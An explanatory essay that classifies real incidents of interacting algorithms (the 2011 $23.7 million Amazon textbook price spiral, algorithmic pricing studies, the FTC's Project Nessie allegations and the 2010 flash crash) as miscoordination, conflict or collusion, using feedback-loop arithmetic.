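# Classifying real incidents of interacting algorithms as miscoordination or conflict

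## What miscoordination, conflict and collusion mean, and how each case is tested

Many computer programs act on information from other programs. Pricing software reads competitors' prices, trading software reads the latest trades, and a driverless car adjusts to the cars around it. Occasionally the programs all follow their instructions correctly and still produce a result that none of their owners wanted. In 2011 two booksellers' programs pushed the asking price of a biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million, a price at which neither bookseller could expect a sale. People commonly sort failures among AI agents by whether the agents had the same goals or different ones. Some incidents are easy to classify this way. In others the trouble seems to come from how the programs reacted to one another, and it is hard to say what part anyone's goals played.

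### Three failure modes

This classification comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the first technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation. The report distinguishes three "failure modes": miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate by agents that have the same, or nearly the same, preferences over outcomes. Two runners who both want the gold medal have different preferences, because each wants the other to lose. Two members of a relay team have the same preferences, as long as neither cares who gets the credit. People rarely have identical preferences, but programs can, because one owner can give several of them the same objective. Hammond and colleagues also count cases of nearly identical preferences, such as two driverless cars on one road, where a collision would harm each far more than risky overtaking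 could benefit either.

They illustrate miscoordination with a small driving experiment. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022, by training each copy further on specialised examples. One copy learnt the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle. The other learnt to pull over to the left, a convention they describe as Indian. In each run, an ambulance approached from behind on a simulated two-lane road, a separate model described the scene in words, and each model in the pair chose a manoeuvre. A run counted as a failure if the two choices together blocked the ambulance. The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 runs, and a pair without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Both pairs had the same aim, so the difference came from the conventions the models had learnt. The experiment illustrates miscoordination well, but it used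 old models and had no realistic sensors or steering, so its figures don't show how today's cars would perform.

Conflict is the corresponding failure in a mixed-motive setting, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any Pareto-inefficient outcome in such a setting. An outcome is Pareto-inefficient when another was possible that was better for someone and worse for no one.

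An overfished lake illustrates both conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that two boats earn 10 each if both fish lightly and 4 each if both fish heavily, because heavy fishing depletes the stock. If only one boat fishes heavily, it earns 12 and the other earns 2. Each crew earns more by fishing heavily whether the other fishes lightly (12 against 10) or heavily (4 against 2), so both fish heavily and earn 4 each when they could have earned 10. The crews' goals explain this result even if the crews are on excellent terms, because different goals would change it. If the boats pooled their earnings and split them equally, a crew that switched to heavy fishing would cut its own income, from 10 to 7 or from 7 to 4. GovSim, a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues (2024) that Hammond and colleagues describe, tests language models in similar simulations of a shared lake, a pasture and industrial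 pollution. Even the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time.

Collusion is unwanted cooperation. Markets are the standard example, since customers benefit when sellers compete. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices automatically. In a 2020 working paper cited by Hammond and colleagues, Stephanie Assad and three co-authors found that adoption raised station owners' margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

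The scheme omits cases where one side's gain always equals the other's loss. The two sides then have nothing to gain by cooperating, so there is no cooperation that could fail.

The label matters because it affects how we expect the problem to change as AI systems improve. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse with greater capability, because in those cases the agents' objectives themselves diverge from the outcome people want.

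### How much the word "conflict" covers

The definition of conflict does not require hostility or intent. For example, two rival ticket agencies might run programs that query the same booking server. Each program repeats its query more often when the server is slow, which slows the server further until it stops responding. The agencies compete for customers, so the setting is mixed-motive. Both would have preferred fewer queries and a working server, so the outcome is Pareto-inefficient. The breakdown therefore meets the definition of conflict, as does almost any accident between rivals that leaves all of them worse off. If a single agency had owned both programs, the same breakdown would have been miscoordination.

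Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that other writers use "conflict" more narrowly, and explain that they chose the word to distinguish such failures from miscoordination. This usage is harmless for classifying failures, but it misleads readers who take the label for an explanation, which is easy to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the publication in February 2025, defines conflict as failure to cooperate "due to differing goals". The definition in the full text requires only that the goals differ and the outcome is inefficient. The lake case meets both definitions, but the ticket server case meets only the one in the full text, because the agencies' rivalry did not contribute to the overload.

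*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, builds on the causal reading. It treats miscoordination as a "proper failure", in which agents do not reach their objectives, and conflict and collusion as direct consequences of agents maximising their own utility. That is a fair account of the boats, but the ticket agencies' programs maximised nothing, and neither agency reached its objective.

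Writers also sometimes label a conflict as miscoordination. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, apply the three categories to a future market in which AI agents negotiate copyright licences. One of their examples of miscoordination is a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals, paired with a buyer's agent that walks away after two. The two can never agree, even if some price would have suited both. Under the strict definition this is a conflict, because the seller wants a high price and the buyer a low one. The miscoordination label is still understandable, since the mismatch of rules stopped the deal, and a buyer's agent that stayed for a third refusal might have closed it without any change in what either side wanted.

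### Failure modes and risk factors

The taxonomy has a second half that meets part of this difficulty. Besides the failure modes, Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors, mechanisms that can lead to failure whatever the agents' goals are:

- information asymmetries, where one agent knows something that another does not;
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group;
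- selection pressures, where training or competition favours undesirable traits;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to one another set off runaway or unpredictable behaviour;
- problems of commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, where a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has;
- multi-agent security, which covers attacks and weaknesses that arise only among several agents.

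A risk factor can combine with a failure mode. Missing information, for instance, may produce miscoordination among partners and conflict among rivals. Some failures come from agents' "incompetencies or vulnerabilities" rather than from the competent pursuit of an objective, and Hammond and colleagues assign those to the risk factors. In their table of 13 case studies, five are marked only under risk factors, including the stock market flash crash of 6 May 2010. The textbook incident appears in a footnote to the discussion of collusion and, by cross-reference, under feedback loops.

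A pricing rule that can raise prices without limit looks incompetent, which would put its results among the risk factors. But the formal definition of conflict doesn't require the agents to be competent, so the same episode also counts as a conflict if the owners are rivals and both lose by it. The taxonomy allows both classifications but leaves open which one explains the event. Other schemes divide the cases differently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, has a separate class for failures that arise from many agents sharing one environment.

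### Feedback loops and loop gain

A reaction rule is a fixed instruction that determines a program's next action from what it observes, such as "charge 2% less than the cheapest rival". When programs observe one another's actions, their rules can form a feedback loop, in which each program's output affects its own next input through the other programs' reactions.

The familiar example is a microphone too near its loudspeaker. Somebody coughs, the amplifier strengthens the sound, the loudspeaker plays it, and part of it travels back to the microphone. The loop gain, *g*, is the factor by which each trip multiplies a disturbance. A cough of size 1 comes back as *g*, then as *g*², and after *n* trips as *g*ⁿ. With a gain of 0.8, about a tenth of the cough remains after ten trips, and the audience hears at most a brief ringing. With a gain of 1.1, the sound grows to 2.6 times its original size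 after ten trips and to 117 times after fifty, which takes a second or so in an ordinary room. The howl stops growing only when the amplifier reaches its limit, and the sound that started it makes little difference.

The gain of a loop is the product of the gains of its parts, so inspecting one program at a time will not reveal the problem. Suppose that program A always returns 1.2 times the number it receives from program B, and B returns 0.9 times the number it receives from A. The loop gain is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so the numbers grow by 8% a round even though B lowers them every time. If A's factor were 1.1, the loop gain would be 0.99 and the numbers would slowly shrink. A gain can also be negative. At −1.2, each round overshoots in the opposite direction by more than the round before, so the threshold applies to the size of the gain, whatever its sign. Real programs have delays, thresholds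 and upper limits, so a single constant rarely describes them completely, but it does distinguish a disturbance that fades from one that grows.

This arithmetic doesn't involve anyone's goals. The singer, the sound engineer and the audience all want the howl to stop, but it continues until someone reduces the gain, for example by moving the microphone.

### Whose goals

A microphone clearly has no goals, but a pricing program is a less clear case, because a goal might belong to the program, to its owner (the person or firm it runs for, often called the principal) or to whoever designed the system the programs share.

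In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent, roughly, if it would change how it acts once its actions began to have different effects. A program that always charges 2% less than the cheapest rival would keep doing so even if low prices began to drive customers away, so it is not an agent by this test. Its owner is an agent, because the owner would notice the lost sales and rewrite the rule. Software that learns its prices by trial and error would also adapt, so there is more reason to say it has a goal of its own. Hammond and colleagues use a looser standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which ascribes a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior. For a fixed rule the two standards agree in practice, since anyone who knows the rule can already predict everything the program will do.

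A program can therefore fail to do what its owner wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models AI systems that act for human principals and separates two kinds of problem. Control concerns whether each system serves its principal, and cooperation concerns how well the parties do together. Either can fail because of poor alignment or poor capabilities. Two firms that appear to be in conflict may each have lost control of their software.

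The designers of the shared system, such as a marketplace, a stock exchange or a communication protocol, also have aims. Collusion is a failure only in relation to those aims or the interests of the public the designers serve. The higher petrol margins, for example, were a failure only because the market is supposed to hold prices down. Designers can also change a loop without changing any participant's goals, for instance by halting trading when prices move too fast.

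### Four questions for each incident

These distinctions lead to four questions that one can put to any incident.

1. Whose goals are meant, and does the program have any beyond its rule?
2. Were those goals the same, partly opposed or opposed?
3. Would all parties have preferred another available outcome?
4. Would changing the goals, with the reaction rules left as they were, have prevented the failure?

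Whether an incident is miscoordination or conflict depends on how the parties' goals compare and whether another outcome would have been better for all of them. If one party profited from the accident and would have been worse off without it, the outcome may be Pareto-efficient, however much it harmed everyone else. In that case, even the broad definition of conflict does not apply.

Asking whether different goals would have changed the outcome tests whether the label explains anything. In the driving experiment, the goals were the same and a better outcome was available, so "miscoordination" is correct. But models that gave the ambulance twice the priority would still have blocked it, with one pulling left and the other right. The label still has some practical value, because it means nobody needs to be paid or persuaded and a shared convention would be enough. On the lake, by contrast,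 different goals would change the outcome. Each crew's rule is to do whatever pays best, so the catch changes when what pays changes, even if the rule stays the same.

For a program with a fixed rule, the answer is no, because a change in goals that leaves the rule unchanged cannot alter what the program does. The evidence has to show whether the rule was fixed, or whether the program or a person behind it was adjusting to results as the crews do. Goals can also matter earlier, when an owner picks the rule. If rivalry led a firm to choose a fast or reckless rule it would not otherwise have used, the firm's goals are part of the cause, even though changing them could not have stopped the loop once it was running.

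## Two Amazon booksellers' programs and a $23.7 million textbook, 2011

The textbook was *The Making of a Fly* by Peter Lawrence, a classic of developmental biology published in 1992 and out of print by 2011. Almost everything known about its price comes from Michael Eisen, a fruit-fly biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wanted to buy a copy. In his blog post *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) recorded the prices he saw and worked out the rules behind them.

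### The prices and the two rules

In April 2011 a researcher in Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy an extra copy of the textbook and found 17 on offer. Fifteen were used, starting at $35.54. The other two were new, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen first suspected a joke, but both sellers looked like real businesses. One had over 8,000 customer ratings in the past year and the other had 125,000. When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million, and he began checking the page constantly.

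| When | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | $1,730,045.91 | $2,198,177.95 |
| Next day | just under $2.8 million | just under $2.8 million |
| That evening | about $2.78 million (calculated) | $3,536,675.57 |
| 18 April | about $18.65 million (calculated) | $23,698,655.93 |
| After the reset of 19 April | $106.23 | $134.97 |

On the first day bordeebook's price was 1.270589 times profnath's, and on the second evening the ratio was the same to six decimal places. Over the following days Eisen found that profnath set its price once a day to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, about a sixth of a percent lower. Some hours later bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

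These two multipliers reproduce the recorded prices closely. Two rounds from bordeebook's first price give $3,536,675, and eight more give a price within $50 of the peak. The fit would be much worse if somebody had adjusted prices by hand or if either program had responded to the lack of buyers, so both reaction rules were evidently fixed until 18 April.

On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23. Its rule could not have produced that number from a rival's price in the millions, so something else, most likely a person, set the price. bordeebook's program then multiplied the new price by 1.270589, as before, to get $134.97.

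Eisen could see the sellers' prices but not their reasons, and he presented his explanations as guesses. He presumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. bordeebook puzzled him, because a seller that always asks 27% more than its only competitor should expect no orders. Some buyers might pay extra for bordeebook's long record of good feedback, but Eisen thought this was risky to rely on. His preferred explanation was that bordeebook had no copy, had listed the book after seeing profnath's listing, and would buy one elsewhere to fill any order. It would therefore need to charge well above what it would have to pay for the book.

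This guess explains the markup, but Eisen had no confirmation from either seller. He was also vague about how the episode ended, writing only that "somebody ultimately noticed". Retellings in The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) and Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011) were more specific, crediting profnath with spotting the error. That is plausible, since profnath's price moved first.

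### Why the price kept rising

The loop gain is the product of the two multipliers:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

Each daily round therefore raised both prices by almost 27%. After *n* rounds, a starting price *P* becomes *P* × 1.2684ⁿ, which doubles about every 2.9 days. The peak price was about 175,600 times $134.97, and ln(175,600) / ln(1.2684) is 50.8, so the climb from $134.97 takes 51 rounds, or a little over seven weeks.

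The starting price hardly affects the length of the climb, since a start ten times higher would have shortened it by less than ten days. If the loop began near $135, it had been running for about 41 days when Eisen's colleague came across it. Hammond and colleagues stress the speed of automated trading as a reason people struggle to intervene when it goes wrong, but the booksellers had a whole day between rounds, and apparently neither was checking the prices.

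The daily undercutting made little difference, because a cut of 0.17% can offset a markup of only 0.17%. To cancel the actual markup, profnath would have had to undercut by 21.3%. With a cut of 25%, the product of the two pricing multipliers would have been 0.953, and both prices would have fallen by nearly 5% a day towards zero.

If the product of the two multipliers had been below 1, the price would have stopped climbing, but it still would not have been sensible. Neither rule included a fixed amount, such as the cost of the book or the most a reader would pay, so nothing tied the price to the book's value. If Eisen's guess is right, bordeebook's rule did reflect a kind of cost, because it added 27% to the price of profnath's copy. This is an ordinary way for a reseller to set a price as long as the supplier's price has some independent basis, but profnath was basing its price on bordeebook's.

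The used copies at $35.54 had no influence either, although they were on the same page. According to *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019), an economic study that mentions the textbook in a footnote, pricing programs typically adjust to the average price of a set of competitors. Here each program used only the other seller's price. If bordeebook's program had instead used the average of all 16 other copies, and the used ones had cost $50 on average (an invented figure), profnath's price would have counted for a sixteenth of the average. The loop gain would have been about 0.08, and bordeebook's price would have settled near $65.

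Resetting the price did not change the loop. The $134.97 price shows that bordeebook's rule was still running afterwards. If profnath's had resumed too, the price would have returned to its peak around 9 June. Eisen did not record whether that happened.

A lasting repair has to change a rule or add a limit, and one seller can do it alone. If profnath's program had capped its price at $200, it would have reached that limit on the third day after the reset and stayed there, with bordeebook's price staying at $254.12. Wired similarly concluded that sellers who use such programs need to set limits. Replacing bordeebook's 27% markup with a fixed margin of $28.74, the gap after the reset, would have been a weaker repair. The price would have risen by less than $29 a day and taken years to approach a ceiling of about $16,900.

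### What the sellers' goals explain

The programs had no goals beyond their rules. Under the test Kenton and colleagues propose, an agent would have changed its behaviour once its prices stopped attracting buyers, but these programs carried on for weeks. The relevant goals are those of the two sellers, who wanted to sell at a profit, and of Amazon, which wanted its marketplace to show prices that somebody might pay.

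If Eisen's guess is right and bordeebook had no stock, the two sellers were hardly rivals. If a customer had ordered from bordeebook at $134.97, and bordeebook had then bought profnath's copy for $106.23, profnath would have received the same amount as from a direct sale. Only bordeebook would have cared which seller the customer chose, because its margin of $28.74, before postage and fees, depended on it. Their interests still clashed a little, since a reseller wants its supplier to charge less, but mostly both needed a customer. The setting is mixed-motive whether or not bordeebook had a copy, with much less rivalry if it didn't.

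A better outcome was clearly available, since profnath could have sold its book at any price that a lab or library would pay, and bordeebook would have been no worse off. However, the rising prices must have passed through a range that was high but still payable. Starting from $134.97, bordeebook's price would have reached $275 after three rounds and $713 after seven. A library in urgent need might have paid $275, and the seller would then have gained from the loop. There is no record of such a sale, and by the time Eisen looked, prices were far above that range.

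If both shops had the same pricing rules but belonged to one owner who wanted only to sell the book, every price in the table would be the same to the cent. Only the classification would change, to miscoordination. The sellers' aims did matter when they chose their rules. A wish to be cheapest explains the 0.9983 multiplier, and reselling without stock would explain the 1.270589 multiplier.

Under the strict definition, miscoordination is the wrong label for this case because the sellers' actual preferences differed. The case still resembles miscoordination in that nobody would have had to pay or persuade either seller to accept a price cap of, say, $1,000, since neither had anything to lose by it.

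The case fits the formal definition of conflict, because the setting was mixed-motive and the outcome was Pareto-inefficient. But it differs from the overfished lake in an important way. Brown and MacKay remark in their footnote that the textbook price "was not an equilibrium". An equilibrium exists when nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. On the lake, heavy fishing by both crews is an equilibrium, because neither gains by cutting back alone, so both can understand their predicament perfectly and remain stuck. In contrast, profnath could have ended its part of the trouble on any day by typing in a lower price, which seems to be what happened once somebody noticed.

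This helps tell the two kinds of failure apart, because noticing a bad outcome is not enough to fix it when the parties' goals sustain it. Wired nevertheless called the episode a "comical automated price war". In a price war, sellers cut prices to win customers from each other, but here prices rose and there were no customers to win.

Collusion seems a poor label for this episode, despite the high price, because colluding sellers raise prices to levels customers will still pay, and nobody was going to pay $23.7 million. Hammond and colleagues mention the episode in a footnote to their passage on collusion in markets, call it amusing and "fortunately harmless", and later cite it as a simpler example of a feedback loop than the flash crash.

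The case fits much better with the feedback loops than with collusion. In their account of destabilising dynamics, Hammond and colleagues treat a group of agents as a system of equations that determine how certain quantities change over time. If the agents do not adapt, their actions change while their strategies stay fixed. The textbook case fits this description exactly, since the changing prices were the actions and the two fixed multipliers were the strategies. An investigator looking for collusion would have looked for profits and found none. The case's place in the passage on collusion is still understandable, because that passage is about pricing programs that can harm customers even when nobody intends it.

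### When reacting to a rival pays

Pricing programs that react to each other can also benefit their owners by raising prices. Brown and MacKay studied how this might happen without an agreement between sellers. From April 2018 to October 2019, they collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large American online retailers. Two could change a price within an hour, one changed prices once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday.

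The two fastest retailers reacted to the slower ones. In the three days after a weekly retailer changed a product's price, they changed their own prices for that product 13% and 34% more often than in an average three-day period. Faster retailers also charged less. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged roughly 30% more. Brown and MacKay concluded that shipping and distribution costs were not the main reason for the gaps, although they acknowledge that differences in demand might play a part.

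In their model, a fast reaction can raise both sellers' prices. In a version with invented figures, two shops sell a medicine that costs them nothing. Each sells 24 bottles a day, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's price. If the shops set their prices at the same moment, each does best to charge $8 and earns $128 a day.

If one shop instead uses a program that reacts at once, its owner sets it to charge $6 plus a quarter of the rival's price, which is the most profitable reply to any price. The slow shop's owner knows that the program will respond to any price cut with a cut of its own, so cutting wins fewer customers than before. The slow shop now does best by charging $8.57, and the program then charges $8.14. The slow shop earns $128.57 a day and the fast one $132.61. The slow shop could earn more by dropping to $8.04 if the fast shop's price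 stayed at $8.14, but the program's reply wipes out that gain.

In practice the reply comes after a delay, and the model allows for this. The slow firm weighs its profit before the reaction against its profit after it:

(1 − α) × profit before the reaction + α × profit after the reaction

α is the share of the period, weighted by how many customers arrive, that remains after the fast firm has replied. When α is 0, the firms are in effect choosing simultaneously, and both shops in the example charge $8. When α is 1, the slow firm cares only about what happens after the reply, and the prices are $8.57 and $8.14. Values of α between 0 and 1 give prices between these. The result holds generally for substitute products, provided that each firm's best reply to a rival's higher price is to raise its own.

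The effect can be larger when both firms commit to rules that depend on each other's prices. Simple linear rules can then sustain prices as high as a cartel's, without the threats of punishment on which collusion usually depends. Brown and MacKay also fitted a model to the prices and market shares of the five retailers and estimated that algorithmic pricing raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market in which all firms set prices simultaneously. These figures come from a simulation, since nobody could observe the same market without the algorithms.

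Like bordeebook's rule, the fast shop's rule multiplies the rival's price, but it multiplies by only a quarter and adds $6, an amount based on what customers will pay. If both shops used this rule, the loop gain would be 1/16, and even prices starting at $23.7 million would return to $8 within nine rounds.

The prices depend a good deal on the sellers' goals. The slow shop charges $8.57 because that price is the most profitable. If a charity ran the shop and wanted the medicine to be as cheap as possible, it would charge less, and the fast shop's program would lower its price too, without any change to its rule.

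None of the three failure modes describes the result well. Both sellers earn more than they would by pricing simultaneously, so it would be strange to call this a failure to cooperate. Customers pay more, as they would under collusion, but each firm is acting alone. Hammond and colleagues cite Brown and MacKay's article among the evidence that pricing algorithms may learn to collude, but Brown and MacKay call their mechanisms "non-collusive" and present the effect as a reason for regulators to worry about more than collusion. A high price set by algorithms therefore doesn't prove that anyone cooperated.

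A later working paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), considers one firm that commits for several periods to a fast pricing program. If the rival charges less than a target price, the program quickly undercuts it, so a rival that cares only about its current profit does best to charge more.

In this model, the firm with the program can earn more than its share of a cartel's profits, and customers can end up worse off than under a cartel. The rival doesn't have to know about the program. If it tries different prices and watches its own profits, it will gradually raise its prices because every cut seems to bring disappointing profits. The work is theoretical and had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, but it shows how one firm might deliberately exploit another's way of reacting.

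### Project Nessie

Eisen wrote that he and his friends also soon began to wonder how to profit from predicting a seller's prices to the fifth significant digit. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, alleges that Amazon was already doing something similar on a much larger scale.

The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, and parts of the complaint made public that November describe a pricing tool known internally as Project Nessie. According to the complaint, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported, Amazon began testing the tool in 2010 to see whether other online shops tracked its prices. It then allegedly raised the prices of products where it predicted the others would follow. When they did, Amazon allegedly kept the higher price (Fortune, 2023). The FTC puts the resulting excess profit at more than $1 billion. It also claims that Amazon switched the tool off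 during periods of public scrutiny and on again afterwards. In a heading of the complaint, the FTC accuses Amazon of having "manipulated other online stores' pricing algorithms".

A hypothetical case shows why prediction would matter. Suppose Amazon sells a kettle for $20, and another shop's program always matches Amazon's price. If Amazon raises its price to $22, the shop does too, and customers have nowhere cheaper to go. If the shop instead stayed at $20, Amazon would lose sales. Because the program multiplies Amazon's price by exactly 1, the increase neither grows nor fades. Amazon could set whatever price it wanted, and the program would keep it there.

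Amazon denies that this was the purpose. Its spokesman Tim Doyle said that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool. In his fuller statement, in Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents*, he said that Amazon used Nessie to try to stop its price matching from driving some prices unsustainably low. He said the tool ran for a few years on a subset of products, did not work as intended, and ended several years ago.

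On this account, Nessie was a remedy for something like the textbook spiral in reverse. This is plausible, because if one shop matches its rival's price and the rival always charges 1% less, the loop gain is 0.99 and the price slides towards zero unless a rule contains a floor. A 2024 study by the economist Musolff, which Brown and MacKay cite, found that some Amazon sellers account for this with rules that undercut a rival for a while and then jump back to a higher price.

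The FTC and Amazon agree that the tool dealt with shops reacting to one another's prices, but disagree about what Amazon wanted it to achieve. If the FTC is right, Amazon's goal was part of the cause in a way that the booksellers' goals were not. Amazon would have watched the results and decided which increases to keep, and a different goal would have led to different prices even if every rival's program had stayed the same.

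The nearest label would then be collusion, since sellers' prices rose together at the customers' expense. It would still fit only loosely, because the other shops need not have agreed to anything, or even known that Amazon was testing them. The claim, as Doyle described it, is that Nessie was an unfair method of competition, which puts the responsibility on Amazon alone.

No trial has yet tested these allegations. In an order unsealed in October 2024, Judge John Chun allowed the FTC's case to proceed and dismissed some of the individual states' claims, as reported in ABC News' *Judge rules the FTC can proceed with antitrust lawsuit against Amazon*. Doyle pointed out that the court had to assume the alleged facts were true at that early stage.

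The trial was originally planned for October 2026 but slipped to late March 2027, a start date the parties were disputing when Koenig (2026) wrote *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. On 9 October 2026 the judge refused to postpone it further, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*. A week later Amazon asked him to remove the Nessie claims from the case, according to Riley (2026) in *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*. In late November each side filed its opposition to the other's attempts to narrow the trial, and on 1 December Koenig (2026) still gave 2027 as the trial year in *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*.

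## The stock market flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, programs reacting to one another did serious damage in the American financial markets in minutes. Share prices, which had already fallen that day, dropped by a further 5% or 6% and then recovered almost as quickly. Hammond and colleagues put the temporary loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

The main account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The staff had trading records and interviews with many of the firms involved, so the order of events is fairly well established. Researchers still disagree about which events mattered most.

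### The E-mini and the people who trade it

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day, and trades only on one electronic exchange in Chicago. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can hedge by selling E-minis, because if the index falls, the gain on the futures offsets the loss on the shares. Offers to buy and sell wait in an order book. A seller in a hurry takes the highest bid, then the next highest, so a large sale pushes the price down quickly when there are few bids in the book.

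Market makers offer both to buy and to sell, and hope to sell what they buy at a slightly higher price. High-frequency traders do something similar by computer, but they trade much more often and rarely hold much for long. Arbitrageurs look for price gaps between markets. If the E-mini is cheap compared with the shares in the index, they buy the E-mini and sell either the shares or SPY, a fund that holds those shares and trades like a share. Arbitrage normally keeps the prices in line, so a fall in one market soon reaches the others.

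### From 2:32 to 3 p.m.

Investors began the day worried about Greek government debt. At about 1 p.m. New York time the euro began to fall sharply, and by 2:30 the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 2.5%. The value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini's order book had also fallen, from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators' staff did not name the company, but officials identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Waddell & Reed used a popular selling program from Barclays Capital and chose the settings.

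The company had made a sale at least this large within the previous year. That time its staff entered some orders by hand and used several programs that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May it used a single program, set to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no minimum price or duration. The program sold everything in about 20 minutes.

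High-frequency traders probably bought the first batches, and together they built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they reduced it by about 2,000. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, a third of all the volume, but most of their purchases and sales cancelled out. The E-mini fell by about 3% in the same four minutes. Arbitrageurs bought some of the cheap futures and sold SPY and individual shares, and SPY also fell by about 3%.

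During the steepest part of the fall, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The investigators called this "hot potato" trading because the same contracts were passing repeatedly among firms that did not want to keep them. The price fell by another 1.7% to its low for the day, 1,056 points. Bids worth about $58 million remained, less than 1% of the morning's level.

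At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard on the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to prevent one triggered order from setting off the next when the order book has too few orders to absorb them, as Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (2017). During the stop, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. It then reopened the market with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day. The price steadied and soon began to climb.

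The worst falls in share prices were still to come. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had set their systems to pause after a large price move, so that people could check what was happening before trading resumed. After the pause, some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market altogether. Others traded by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Meanwhile, sell orders kept arriving. Many were stop-loss orders from small investors, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level.

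Some of these orders had no real buyer and went through at stub quotes, absurd prices such as a penny or $100,000 that dealers enter only to meet a formal duty to quote both a buying and a selling price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. However, over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of the 2:40 price. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal, and that evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade that had been at least 60% away from the 2:40 price.

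### How the selling fed itself

The regulators' description contains a feedback loop:

1. The program sells E-minis at 9% of the previous minute's volume.
2. High-frequency traders buy some of them, reach the limit of what they are willing to hold, and sell them on, often to one another. Volume rises.
3. The program reacts to the higher volume by selling faster.
4. The price falls, and other buyers cancel their bids or wait. The next batch of selling meets fewer buyers, so the price falls further and more contracts circulate among the fast traders.

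Albert Kyle, a finance professor and one of Kirilenko's co-authors, argues in his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the surge in trading volume sped up the program's selling and probably increased its temporary effect on the price. The title of economist Donald Marron's blog post, *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), suggests that he reached the same conclusion on the day the regulators' findings came out.

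The 9% setting was a poor guide because the seller used volume to judge how much the market could absorb. That is reasonable on an ordinary day, when heavy trading usually means many buyers. But during the seconds of hot potato trading, volume was high and there were few buyers. The fast traders' holdings grew by only 200 contracts while 27,000 changed hands.

A rough calculation shows when this part of the loop would sustain itself. If each extra contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of extra trading within the minute, counting every time it changes hands, the program sells 0.09*m* more contracts in the next minute, so the loop gain is 0.09*m*. If a contract changes hands three times before reaching somebody who wants to keep it, the gain is 0.27 and the extra selling soon dies away. For the gain to exceed 1, and the selling to keep growing, *m* must be above 11. Nobody has published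 a figure for *m* that afternoon. It must have risen sharply as the fast traders began passing contracts round, but the 9% rule alone does not show that a runaway was inevitable.

The program's pace also can't explain the price by itself. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute, as the price fell. It then sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, or nearly 6,700 a minute, while the price rose because buyers had returned.

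This helps explain why such a short stop could have worked. Five seconds without trading made little difference to the program, which looked back over a whole minute and did not slow down. The stop acted on the fourth step by giving people and programs a moment to enter bids without the price moving away from them. At 2:45:28 the buy side of the book held fewer than 1,050 contracts. At its earlier average pace, the program could have used these up in about 23 seconds if no new bids had arrived. Nobody can test whether the price would have turned without the stop, but it turned at exactly that point, and none of the traders' goals had changed in those five seconds.

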